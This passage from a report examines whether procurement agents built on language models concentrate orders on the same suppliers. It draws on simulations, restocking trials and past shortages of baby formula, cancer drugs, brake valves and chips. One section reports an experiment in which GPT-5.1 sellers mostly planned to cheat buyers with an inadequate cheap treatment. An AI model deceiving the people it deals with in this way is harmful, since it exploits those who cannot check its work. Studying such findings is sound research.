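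Different priorities and partly random answers protected the language-model agents from this. Random differences between runs made orders erratic in the beer game, but they help spread demand when buyers compete for trucks. The comparison puts the program at a disadvantage, though, because a real company would set its own weights and let the program try a fourth carrier. The result shows the danger of combining identical rules with short lists, but it is weak evidence on whether companies should prefer agents to formulas.

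### Showing how much capacity is left

Ezaki and colleagues then tested several changes to what the platform shows, and one change to the agents themselves. All used lists of twenty carriers:

| Change | Top three's final share of first choices | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | – |
| Remaining capacity shown | 29% | Yes |
| Shippers split among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% | No |
| List order fixed | about 42% | No |
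| Carriers' popularity shown | about 44% | No |
| True reliability shown instead of ratings | 46% | No |
| Ratings frozen at their starting values | 43% | No |

Showing remaining capacity worked because the figure changed during the day. An agent that chose late could see that the favourite carrier was full and pick another, so agents did not crowd onto one carrier. The shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, because loads that would have gone undelivered reached their destinations, so only part of the shippers' gain came at the carriers' expense.

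The remedy depends on agents choosing one after another. If all fifty read the list at the same time, each would see that its preferred supplier had no orders, and the figure would give none of them a reason to choose another. To get the same benefit, a platform would have to keep the figure current and reserve capacity as each agent chose.

The average fell slightly when vendors were mixed to reduce monoculture, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The mixture also varied only the model, not the instructions.

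*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that different models have similar preferences. In the study, twelve mostly small models chose between near-identical items that carried different source names. Where models had strong preferences, their rankings tended to agree. The preferences were weaker for online shopping platforms than for news outlets, so they may also be weak for industrial suppliers. Ezaki and colleagues identified freight carriers by number instead of name, so any shared preference for famous brands would add to the crowding they measured.

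### Crowding without a breakdown

No carrier in the freight market ever fails. Even the least reliable one delivers every load it accepts, because reliability affects only a carrier's reviews. The experiment therefore measures how strongly agents concentrate their orders on a supplier, but not how much they would lose if that supplier stopped delivering.

In this market, losing the largest carrier would probably do little damage. It can move about 70 tons a day, so it never carries more than about 9 percent of the freight, however many agents prefer it. Without it, the other nineteen could still move about 970 tons a day, more than the shippers send. Trucks are also easy to replace at short notice, unlike a custom part.

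The earlier example of 100 buyers with one supplier was more dangerous because that supplier could serve them all. A chemical plant with ample spare capacity would reject no orders and might not raise its price, so buyers would have no reason to switch to its competitors. Markets correct crowding best where suppliers are small, which is also where crowding does the least damage.

Carriers also cannot go out of business in the simulation. In one of the more concentrated runs, four carriers received no first choices in the final week. A month is too short to show whether such carriers would survive on other companies' overflow.

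### Evidence from shopping agents

Several experiments test agents that shop for consumers. These agents buy a single item, such as a toothbrush or a meal, and the purchase involves no factory audit, no long contract and no production line that depends on the delivery. The experiments can reveal tendencies that a model might also show in procurement, but they can't measure the risk to a supply chain.

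Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products in random positions and asked each to choose a good one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some categories a few products took most of the sales, and two brands of stapler sold nothing.

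The models probably shared a favourite in the freight market because one carrier was both cheap and reliable, but differed on fitness watches because these have no obvious ranking. Using models from different vendors may therefore spread demand better when no supplier is clearly the best.

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products stayed the same, but one watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories. If many companies' procurement agents ran on one model, an update like this could make orders surge at one supplier and collapse at another overnight, even though the buyers' needs had not changed.

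Agents can also search less widely than their speed would allow. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents looked for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever the third. A business gained more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

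When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Even then, most models contacted only a few businesses. These models are now old, and newer ones may search better, but the result weakens the hope that easier searching will automatically give companies more alternative suppliers.

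### When the cheap seller cheats

A low price is more dangerous when the buyer can't judge what it is getting. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this situation with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each buyer has a large or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. An expensive treatment solves either problem, while a cheap one solves only the small problem, so a seller can save money by giving everyone the cheap treatment.

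The sellers planned to do this in 87 to 100 percent of cases with a large problem, unless their instructions told them to care about the buyers. The buyers chose mainly on price and kept returning to sellers that had let them down, even when they could recognise them. Procurement agents that behaved this way would favour the unreliable low bidders described in auction theory.

This study allows a rare comparison with people, who played almost the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment. With human players, sellers who had any customers averaged about 1.5 or 1.6 each, close to what random choice would give. With agents, the average was between 2.5 and 4.0 in all 16 versions of the market. Concentration was clearly higher with agents, but agents also played the sellers, and their price cuts may account for part of the concentration.

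Although the buying agents did worse than human buyers on some measures, they earned more in three of four versions when the sellers had no special instructions, mostly because prices were lower. A company that looked only at average earnings could easily miss both the cheating and the concentration.

### Do agents check their suppliers?

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a wholesale business to run for 30 simulated days. This is closer to procurement than consumer shopping is, because the agents buy stock in bulk. The market has 831 suppliers, with offers based on real listings from Alibaba.com. Some suppliers overstate their quality or promise faster delivery than they can manage, and agents find out only after ordering. Agents can look up warning signs about a supplier and keep a list of backups.

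Pan and colleagues don't report how often the models did either. The closest figure they give is how often the models refreshed changing information such as tariffs and market events. The rate was 87 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 percent for GPT-5.5, 42 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and below 20 percent for the other twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money with a rate of only 10 percent, so frequent checking wasn't necessary for success.

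Tests with fixed programs suggest that careless loyalty to a cheap supplier leaves a buyer with less money in the simulated market, even within a month. A program that pursued supplier discounts made 5.5 unsuitable purchases per run and finished with $88,462, while one with no preferred suppliers finished with $105,382.

Preparing for trouble earned much less. A program that responded to incidents affecting products, suppliers or routes finished with $106,693, only 3.5 percent more than one that ignored them. A program that chased misleading signals finished with $74,264. Pan and colleagues suggest using records from the arena to train future agents. An agent trained there for profit would learn to avoid false alarms and bad bargains, but would have little reason to learn to pay for a backup supplier.

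## What is known from automated purchasing in companies

Since October 2025, a single neural network has managed restocking for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its Chinese shopping site. It covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *DeepStock*). The network decides how much to order but does not choose the supplier. Companies have given software much less freedom to agree contracts with suppliers.

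### How much authority agents have

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three stages of automation. In the first, the software drafts a contract or flags a risk, and a person deals with the supplier. In the second, the software can adjust prices within set limits, but a person still makes the important decisions. The shipping company Maersk is at this stage, because an expert approves each final agreement. In the third, the software closes the deal itself, within fixed limits on what it may do.

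The examples given of the third stage are narrow. Walmart's software negotiates restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. The chipmaker AMD lets software edit contracts such as non-disclosure agreements, a task that is barely part of purchasing.

Broader claims about adoption call for some caution. Revilla and Saenz cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, but a company whose tool only drafts emails would count towards that half. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* names Boeing and BP as users of negotiation software, but cites the vendors' own websites as evidence.

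### Walmart and Pactum

By 2021, Walmart was a customer of Pactum, whose chatbot negotiates contracts (Fortune, 2021). According to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), companies don't have enough staff to negotiate with most of their suppliers, while strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement. The agent therefore often negotiates with suppliers that no one would otherwise have negotiated with.

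This limits the danger, since few of these suppliers are likely to be critical. But a shortage of a cheap part can stop a production line as easily as a shortage of an expensive one, so the size of a contract is a poor guide to the harm its loss would do.

Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* describes limits that the customer sets before launch. Anything outside these limits goes to the customer's staff. The limits can prevent a bad deal, but they would not catch many individually acceptable deals that all squeeze suppliers in the same way.

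The savings figures come from marketing too. A profile of Pactum on the website of ProcureCon, a trade conference, puts the gain at 3 to 10 percent of the value of negotiated contracts, with no comparison group. It also lists better working capital, the cash tied up in daily business, as a benefit. A buyer can improve its working capital by paying suppliers later.

Suppose a small supplier sells a retailer $1.2 million of goods a year and makes a profit of $60,000. If the retailer pays after 30 days, it owes the supplier about $100,000 at any time. If it pays after 60 days, it owes about $200,000, and the supplier has to borrow the extra $100,000. At 12 percent interest, that costs the supplier $12,000 a year, a fifth of its profit. A retailer that can borrow at 5 percent saves only $5,000, so the two companies' combined costs rise by $7,000. The supplier also has less room to borrow when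 something goes wrong. It might still accept later payment in exchange for something it values more, such as a longer contract.

Companies may also lose some of the personal contact that helps in a crisis. A teaching case from Thunderbird business school reports that users of Pactum struggled to maintain supplier relationships. In Elliott and colleagues' model, weaker relationships bring a network closer to collapse.

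### The choice of model changes the supplier's profit

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment for goods that cost 30 a unit to make and sold for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

When the same model played both buyer and seller, the buyer's average share of the profit was 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 percent with Google's and 40 percent with OpenAI's. When demand is high, the best possible contract creates a total expected profit of about 2,160. At those shares, the seller would keep about 650 with Qwen models and 1,300 with OpenAI's.

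A company that switched vendors could therefore change the terms for thousands of suppliers at once without intending to. The instructions mattered even more. Most of the variation in how agents split the profit came from how much the instructions made each side lose by delaying.

The least capable group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, although they were instructed to reject such offers. The most capable group never did. A simple profit check outside the agent would catch these contracts, but it would not catch a legal, profitable contract that leaves the supplier barely able to survive.

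The experiment had one buyer and one seller, and neither could trade with anyone else, so it can't show whether squeezed suppliers would leave. The tested models are also no longer the newest.

### Measured results of automated restocking

Amazon has run some of the best-designed tests. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, randomly assigned 10,000 products either to a neural network or to the existing ordering formula for 26 weeks. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three later trials, in which "reward" roughly means revenue minus purchasing costs. The table sets these beside the results from Alibaba, where Xie and colleagues measured stock by the average number of days a unit waits before it sells:

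| Test | Compared with | Change in stock | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 26 weeks | Existing formula | −12% | No clear change in revenue |
| Amazon, trial 1 | Existing formula | −15.2% | No clear change in reward |
| Amazon, trial 2 | Existing formula | +11.1% | Reward up 3.5% |
| Amazon, trial 3 | Existing formula | +3.3% | Reward up 2.7% |
| Alibaba, July 2024 | Other imported products | −9.5 days | Stockout rate down 0.83% |
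| Alibaba, April 2025, imported products | Simulation of the old system | −1 day | No clear change in stockouts |
| Alibaba, April 2025, domestic products | Simulation of the old system | −2 days | No clear change in stockouts |

The large improvement in July 2024 is the least convincing result, because Alibaba chose products with inventory problems for that pilot, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

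Automation doesn't always reduce stock. In Amazon's second and third trials, the policy came from a simulation with a more realistic model of deliveries, and it held more stock and earned more. In the simulation behind the 26-week test, suppliers always delivered orders in full. Madeka and colleagues acknowledge that when suppliers fall short, a policy that buys more may do better simply because it holds a larger buffer. Training without supplier failures doesn't reward an agent for holding stock against them.

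*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) found that stores with a recommendation system reordered when they had more stock left.

Alibaba's network uses a version of the order-up-to policy, setting the stock target by multiplying recent sales and forecasts by learned weights. In Chen and colleagues' theory, a target that moves with recent sales causes a bullwhip effect. The results don't include order variability, so it is unknown whether Alibaba's suppliers see larger swings in orders.

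The financial gain is modest for such a large company. Alibaba estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock, out of about 5 billion, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. If holding less stock added more than 133 million yuan to the losses from a disruption that happens once in ten years, the extra losses would outweigh those savings.

None of the results in the table cover order variability, supplier concentration or losses from disruptions. A 26-week test has only about a 5 percent chance of including a once-in-ten-years disruption. According to *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), Amazon has traditionally tested each metric separately for statistical significance when deciding whether to launch or withdraw a new policy. Such tests can't detect losses from a rare disruption that doesn't happen while they are running.

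### Evidence that agents can help in a crisis

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from an earlier system at Alibaba. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms whose orders were final with human buyers during China's COVID-19 lockdowns. The human buyers' panic ordering caused a bullwhip effect, which the algorithms could reduce. Products managed by humans had both larger orders and more stockouts, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

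Large orders made shortages worse because suppliers took longer to fill them. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gives an example in which doubling an order increases the lead time by 30 percent and cuts the share delivered by 20 percent. A retailer whose algorithm learns this relationship benefits from not over-ordering. If every retailer used such an algorithm, the queue at the supplier might be shorter for all of them. This is the opposite of the feedback loop in which late deliveries lead agents to order more.

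Part of the difference in the lockdown results may come from the products, because the algorithms suited slow-selling products best and people kept many of the fast sellers. More importantly, Alibaba has since replaced that system, so the results may not apply to the network that now restocks everything. The new network trains on simulated deliveries that always arrive after a fixed delay. Xie and colleagues admit that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if delivery times vary a lot, but they argue that easier training is worth the simplification.

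Software can also find exposed suppliers quickly. Revilla and Saenz report that the veterinary company IDEXX used AI to identify which of its more than 70 suppliers were vulnerable to sanctions on Russia, so it could adjust their contracts in advance. A working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* found that efficiency gains at manufacturers using AI spread to suppliers that didn't use it. But greater efficiency doesn't necessarily make a supply chain more resilient, and finding exposed suppliers faster helps only if another supplier has spare capacity.

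### Do companies that adopt AI use more suppliers?

If AI makes it cheaper to find suppliers, companies that use it should depend less on a few of them. Most of the available studies, which cover companies listed in China, support this. *AI applications and supply chain concentration* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured AI use from the text of annual reports between 2007 and 2021 and found that it reduced concentration. *Centralization or diversification?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for 144 hospitality companies. *Research on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the "Lock-in Effect"* (Zhou and Su, 2026) found that AI made companies less locked in to their suppliers, but the effect was significant only in manufacturing.

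In contrast, Qi, Qi and Jing (2025) found in *The impact of artificial intelligence technology on the resilience of drone enterprise supply chain* that AI made drone companies' supply chains more resilient, partly by increasing concentration. In a shortage, a small company may get better treatment as an important customer of one supplier than as a minor customer of five.

These findings may reveal little about procurement agents. Annual reports show how much a company writes about AI, but that AI could be factory robots or a customer chatbot. Growing companies may also invest in AI and add suppliers at the same time without one causing the other. Han and colleagues' result held when they checked for this kind of problem, but most of their data predate agents that run on language models.

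*Does Supply Chain Digitalization Policy Reshape Supplier Selection?* (2026) has a stronger design, because it follows companies before and after the Chinese government put them in a digitalisation programme. Among their new suppliers, the share with above-median AI capability rose by about 3.2 percentage points. The change is small and isn't a measure of concentration, but it suggests that digitalisation can steer many buyers towards the same kind of supplier.

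Even better statistics on single companies would also miss the risk that arises when many companies depend on the same suppliers. Suppose 100 companies each buy everything from a different supplier, and then, on their agents' recommendation, all split their orders equally between the same two. Each company's dependence on its largest supplier falls from 100 to 50 percent, so a firm-level study would record diversification. Yet the failure of either supplier would now affect all 100 companies instead of one.

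### Data that would show fragility forming

Detecting this would require the names of suppliers as well as the share of purchases that goes to the largest ones. China's data are a start, because the securities regulator requires listed companies to disclose how much they buy from their top five suppliers, according to *Supplier concentration and corporate innovation input*. However, *Does the risk of major customer need to be balanced?* describes disclosure of supply chain information as voluntary. If so, companies could leave out a dependence they would rather not reveal.

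Even complete figures on purchases would not show the loss of a backup supplier that a company rarely uses. If a manufacturer buys all its valves from one supplier and removes the only approved alternative from its list, the share it buys from its largest supplier stays at 100 percent. Researchers would need to know how many approved suppliers each critical part has, how long it would take to approve a new one, and whether the existing ones still have spare capacity. Payment delays and closures among suppliers that lost contracts would show whether agents were driving alternatives out of the market.

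The most useful records on ordering agents would be daily orders and sales for each product, before and after a company hands ordering over to an agent. Researchers could calculate the bullwhip ratio directly from these. Records from several companies, with the model and version each agent used, would also show whether copies of the same model raise their orders on the same day.

Companies could make such comparisons much more reliable by introducing agents at randomly chosen warehouses first and keeping the old system at the others for several years. When a port closed or a supplier failed, they could compare lost sales and recovery times under the two systems.

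## Past shortages in which low-cost purchasing met a shock

Procurement agents are too new to have a record of shortages, but people have followed similar cost-minimising rules for decades, and some later ran short of things they badly needed. American states, for example, buy baby formula under a rule that an agent could follow unchanged.

### Baby formula from the lowest bidder

More than half of the formula American babies drink comes through WIC, a food programme for low-income families. GAO's *WIC Infant Formula* (2025), an audit for Congress, explains that since 1989, federal law has generally required each state, alone or in a group, to invite sealed bids and choose the lowest net price. The net price is the manufacturer's wholesale price minus the rebate it pays the state. The winner becomes the main supplier to the state's WIC families, for 4.7 years on average.

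The average rebate in new contracts for powdered formula peaked in 2020 at 124 percent of the wholesale price. On a can that wholesales for $16, the manufacturer would pay the state $19.84 and lose $3.84 before counting the cost of making the formula. It makes up the loss on sales to other families, who buy more of the winning brand because shops give it more shelf space and hospitals recommend it. GAO estimated that winning a contract raises a brand's share of a state's sales by 58 percentage points among brands that compete for these contracts.

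Rebates under the rule came to $1.6 billion in 2023, enough to pay for 1.3 million of the programme's 6.6 million participants. But the rule also leaves each state heavily dependent on one brand.

In February 2022, Abbott closed its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, for about four months after inspectors found harmful bacteria there. Abbott made around 40 percent of the country's formula, most of it in Sturgis, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

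Estimates of the resulting shortage vary widely. *The Curious Case of Baby Formula in the United States in 2022* gives a national out-of-stock rate of 18 percent in January, 43 percent in early May and 70 percent in late May. *Formula for Disaster* (Muhammad, Yenerall and colleagues, 2023) cites just over 30 percent for late spring. Data companies measure the rate differently, and a missing product can count as out of stock even if a substitute is on the same shelf.

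More than a third of parents with infants told the Census Bureau that the formula shortage had affected them. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) describes a smaller survey of 178 parents, in which 81 percent had switched brands or types. Of the parents who switched brands, 60 percent reported at least one bad effect on their baby, such as stomach trouble.

### How the contracts spread the shortage

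States with Abbott contracts ran short first because their shops stocked little of any other brand. Small shops that mainly served WIC families had particular trouble because they had no relationship with distributors of other brands.

The shortage then spread to states that didn't depend on Abbott. When WIC families in Abbott's states bought a competitor's formula, Abbott paid the rebate, so the competitor kept the full wholesale price. In its own contract states, the competitor still had to pay a rebate. On a $16 can with a 90 percent rebate, it would keep $16 in an Abbott state but only $1.60 in one of its own. Competitors sent some of their formula to Abbott's states, which helped families there but left less for everyone else. Wealthier families also began to keep more formula at home.

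But the contracts probably don't explain why so much production depended on one plant. The National Academies' *Vulnerabilities and Recommendations* (2024) notes that the industry was already highly concentrated in 1987, before the bidding rule, and is similarly concentrated in other rich countries. It concludes that the supply was vulnerable because production was concentrated, not because brands were.

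The rule may still have kept smaller manufacturers from growing. Bidders must offer powder, liquid concentrate and ready-to-feed formula, and supply a whole state or group of states. One small company told the National Academies that it couldn't bid because of the requirement to make several forms. Nobody knows whether such companies would have grown much without the rule.

### Tariffs, regulation and the price of a second supplier

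Imports could have replaced some of the missing formula, but more than 98 percent of the US supply was made domestically. The Cato Institute partly blames restrictive trade policy and criticises the Federal Trade Commission for omitting it from a report on the shortage. Muhammad and colleagues put the average tariff at about 25 percent. They don't consider that prohibitive and think the FDA's approval process keeps out far more formula. Before the pandemic, Australia imported ten times as much formula as the United States, despite having less than a tenth of its population.

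Both barriers slowed the recovery. The FDA relaxed its rules for imports in mid-May, three months after the plant closed, and Congress suspended the tariffs on formula in late July. The pandemic had also disrupted supply before the closure, and roughly a fifth of products were already out of stock in shops.

The purchasing rule therefore seems to have worsened the shortage in particular states, but not to have caused it. Contaminated equipment stopped production, dependence on one plant made the loss large, and import rules kept out replacements. The contracts made it harder for families in states with Abbott contracts to find another brand.

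Contracts with two suppliers would have helped, but states that tried them in the 1980s paid considerably more. Only two companies now bid, so if every state had to choose two winners, both would win whatever they offered and would have little reason to offer large rebates. If rebates fell by a quarter, the programme would lose $400 million a year, the amount that now pays for about 325,000 participants. A state official therefore had good reason to choose the lowest bid, and a procurement agent given the same budget would too.

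### A cancer drug at $6 a dose

In medicine, hospitals came to depend on one factory without any law requiring it. American hospitals buy many of their generic drugs through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for thousands of hospitals. Manufacturers told the FDA that some contracts let these organisations leave as soon as a competitor offers a lower price. Penalties for failing to deliver are generally weak, according to the FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), a government task force report.

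Buyers usually can't tell which factory made a drug or how well the factory is run, so they choose between identical generics on price. A manufacturer that pays for better equipment or a backup production line can't charge more for it. The task force cites research finding that 40 percent of generic drug markets had only one manufacturer and the typical market had two.

Cisplatin and carboplatin are old cancer drugs, and cisplatin cost as little as $6 a dose. By late 2022, one Intas plant in India made more than half of the American supply of both, as KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics* reports. That November, FDA inspectors found hundreds of bags of shredded documents at the plant and signs of a systematic effort to hide quality problems. Intas stopped production, and the FDA announced a cisplatin shortage in February 2023.

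In a survey of academic cancer centres that June, 93 percent were short of carboplatin and 70 percent were short of cisplatin. One practice in Virginia gave some patients with uterine cancer 60 percent of the best dose, then 80 percent after a small delivery. Cisplatin use for head and neck cancer fell by 60 percent, according to the health care journal AJMC, and some substitutes cost thousands of dollars more per dose. These figures don't include any deaths caused by the shortage, which are harder to count.

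CIDRAP's *Life-threatening cancer drug shortages are result of a cascade of troubles* gives reduced platinum production as another possible cause. Both drugs contain the metal, and power cuts and strikes had lowered output in South Africa, which supplies up to 75 percent of the world's platinum. This was probably a minor factor, because Pfizer and Fresenius Kabi both made more carboplatin from March. Weak inspection seems more important. In 2022, the FDA reportedly inspected only 3 percent of Indian sites making drugs for the American market, so dishonest record-keeping could go unnoticed for a long time.

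### Do low prices cause drug shortages?

The task force studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems set off 62 percent of these shortages. To find out whether low profits lay behind them, FDA economists compared the drugs with similar ones that stayed available. They found a clear difference for 86 of the 163:

| Before the shortage | The 86 shortage drugs | Similar drugs without a shortage |
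|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in price | −2.5% | +2.9% |
| Yearly change in revenue | −12.9% | −3.3% |
| Share of the manufacturer's revenue | 0.16% | 0.34% |

The other 77 drugs didn't show these falls in price and revenue. The economists also seem to have sorted the shortage drugs by their price and revenue trends before making the comparison, which would by itself create part of the difference. The data fit the theory that falling prices discourage investment in quality, but they don't prove it, and they suggest it explains at most about half of the cases.

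The evidence on recovery is more convincing. When a product runs short, its price should rise and other companies should make more. Only 18 percent of the shortage drugs had a price rise of at least 50 percent that lasted six months, and only 30 percent returned to their earlier sales level within a year, or by the end of the shortage if that came sooner. In the simulated freight market, rejected loads soon moved to other carriers, but a drug company may need new equipment and regulatory approval before it can expand a sterile production line.

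Just before a typical shortage, three companies were approved to sell the drug but weren't selling it. An agent that counted approved suppliers would treat these companies as backups, even though none of them was making the drug.

### Toyota's brake valves

Toyota's dependence on one supplier was easier to justify, because the supplier was good as well as cheap. In early 1997, Aisin Seiki made about 99 percent of Toyota's P-valves, small parts that help control the rear brakes, and made them all at one plant in Kariya, Japan. On 1 February, a fire destroyed the production lines. Toyota had little stock because its just-in-time system relied on frequent deliveries. Accounts of how much it had left range from four hours' worth to three days' worth.

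Toyota soon had to stop nearly all car production in Japan. It lost roughly 70,000 vehicles of output but later made up much of this with overtime. The first assembly lines restarted within a week of the fire, although some observers had expected the stoppage to last for weeks.

*The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes how more than 200 companies helped with the recovery. Aisin gave them its drawings and whatever tools it could save. Companies that had never made the valves, including a sewing-machine manufacturer, produced them on general-purpose machines. They started work without first settling what Toyota or Aisin would pay, or who owned the designs.

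Extra stock of one cheap part would have helped and cost very little. Suppose Toyota made 15,000 cars a day and each needed a $10 valve. Five extra days of stock would be worth $750,000 and, at an annual holding cost of 10 percent, would cost $75,000 a year. But Toyota couldn't have known that the fire would hit the valve plant. Holding the same extra stock of a thousand such parts would cost $75 million a year, so a company can reasonably decide not to hold extra stock of every part, even if it later regrets not having more of one.

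The fire is also weak evidence against close relationships with a single supplier. Toyota's suppliers had worked with it for years and expected it to treat them fairly afterwards. A buyer that switched suppliers for every small saving might have had more factories to call, but each might have been less willing to help.

### Orders that customers didn't mean to keep

Cisco, which makes network equipment, is an example of what can happen when a buyer fears a shortage more than a high price. In 2000, demand was booming, parts were scarce and customers often waited months. Some ordered the same equipment from several sellers, planning to keep whichever delivery came first. Cisco took the orders as evidence of growth and committed to buying large quantities of parts from its suppliers.

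In early 2001, telecom and internet companies cut their spending. Cisco's sales fell by 30 percent in one quarter, from about $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and it wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory, a small part of which it later used or sold. The loss came from a surplus that grew out of a shortage, as in Lee and colleagues' theory of ration gaming.

Cisco's famous software showed managers orders and sales almost immediately and recorded orders accurately, but it couldn't identify duplicates. According to Paul Kaihla in the magazine *Business 2.0*, demand was also duplicated further upstream, because several contract manufacturers would compete to build the same Cisco products and each tried to reserve the parts. If four of them wanted an order for 5,000 routers, chip makers could see demand for 20,000.

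Cisco's software was only modestly to blame. Managers decided how much to buy, and they expected years of rapid growth to continue. Cisco's competitors Nortel and Lucent also wrote down large inventories that year, so a fault specific to Cisco's software can't be the main explanation. The software's precise, up-to-date figures may have made the managers too confident, though this is hard to prove.

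An agent in Cisco's position could make the same mistake with no managers involved. It would receive real orders from real customers, and its forecast would fit the recent data well. To detect the problem, it would need data on how many customers had placed the same order elsewhere.

### A cheap chip and two governments

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 began with politics rather than purchasing. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents and go into most cars. It made many of them in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging, which turns a piece of silicon into a usable part.

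At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia because it feared the company's owner would move technology and production out of Europe. A few days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. By the end of October, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It expected the chip shortage to reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion (roughly $1 billion). China began to allow some exports again in November.

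Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers test and approve a chip before using it, which can take months. A standard part that costs a few cents can therefore be as hard to replace in an emergency as a custom one.

Buying on price probably helped create the dependence, since packaging chips in China is cheap, but a different purchasing rule might not have prevented the stoppage. This ban applied to one company, so a buyer with two suppliers that both packaged their chips in China would have been safe from it, but not from a wider ban.

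The memory-chip shortage that began around the same time is less useful for this question. AI data centres needed far more memory, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in orders came from customers ordering twice.

### What agents would do faster

Agents could repeat the formula and drug cases most directly, because in both the buyer followed a simple price rule. Agents would also apply the rule more consistently than human buyers. A clause that lets a buyer leave for a lower price has no effect until someone notices a lower price and switches. An agent could check for lower prices and switch every day. Manufacturers' income would then become less certain, and the FDA cites this uncertainty as one reason they are reluctant to invest.

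WIC formula contracts rarely change hands, which gives manufacturers some protection. Between July 2013 and August 2024, they moved to a new manufacturer only 20 times, in 17 states or groups of states. A company that loses one contract still has others and can plan for the next auction. If agents for all the states awarded contracts every quarter and favoured the same bidder, another manufacturer could lose most of its WIC sales at once.

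Much of what went wrong would have happened with any buyer, including the contamination at the Sturgis plant, the document shredding in India and the trade dispute. An agent also couldn't have changed the law that made states choose the lowest bid. But agents might have reduced some of the harm. During the formula shortage, officials knew roughly how much manufacturers were making but couldn't track it between the factory and the shop. Agents could have provided that information by sharing stock data, if their owners had let them.

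### Recovery depended on people

In 2022, a mother could phone her WIC office from a shop and say which brand of formula was on the shelf. The staff then changed her benefit card so that she could buy it on the spot. To allow this, officials had to suspend several rules, and states also needed manufacturers to agree to relax their contracts. Abbott voluntarily paid rebates on its competitors' formula.

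The officials were partly lucky that pandemic disaster declarations were still in force everywhere, since the US Department of Agriculture could not have suspended the rules nationwide without them. Congress has since given the department permanent power to do so, and new contracts must require a manufacturer that recalls its formula to pay rebates on other brands.

In the cancer drug shortage, distributors allocated supplies by each practice's past use, as OncLive's *2023 chemotherapy shortages drove altered treatment plans* describes. This removed the reward for inflating orders, and Lee and colleagues report the same solution at General Motors. Doctors also agreed to save cisplatin for patients it might cure.

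An agent could carry out most of these steps once somebody had authorised them, but deciding to authorise them is harder. An agent that must agree a price before it places an order could not have started the recovery at Toyota, where the work came before the payment. Rules that prevent fraud or overspending in normal times can block a sensible exception in an emergency, unless a person has the power to suspend them quickly.

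Stockpiling and speculation also made shortages worse. The National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024) notes that panic buying and unintended stockpiling deepened the formula shortage. One hospital group built up about six months' stock of some products, far more than it needed. During the cancer drug shortage, speculators raised the price of a $30 bottle of carboplatin to $345.

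Fear of such behaviour can also delay a warning. Premier, which arranges purchases for more than 4,400 hospitals and health systems, understood in December 2022 that the Intas shutdown threatened supplies of both cancer drugs. It didn't raise the alarm immediately, partly to avoid prompting hoarding. The delay left hospitals less time to prepare, but the simulated drug alerts suggest that an earlier warning could have led them to stockpile.

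### Failures without a denominator

All five cases were included because something went wrong, so they can't show how often low-cost purchasing fails. They are consistent with five failures in ten single-supplier arrangements, which would make such purchasing reckless, and with five in 100,000, which might make it a bargain.

The risk of a rare failure is hard to estimate even from a long record of buying under one rule. States had bought formula under the 1989 law for about 33 years when the 2022 shortage began. If that was the only national shortage of its size in the period, and the risk was the same every year, the yearly chance of such a shortage could plausibly be anything from under 0.1 percent to about 17 percent. The rebates are almost certainly worth the risk at the low end of that range, but at the high end a state could expect a crisis about every six years.

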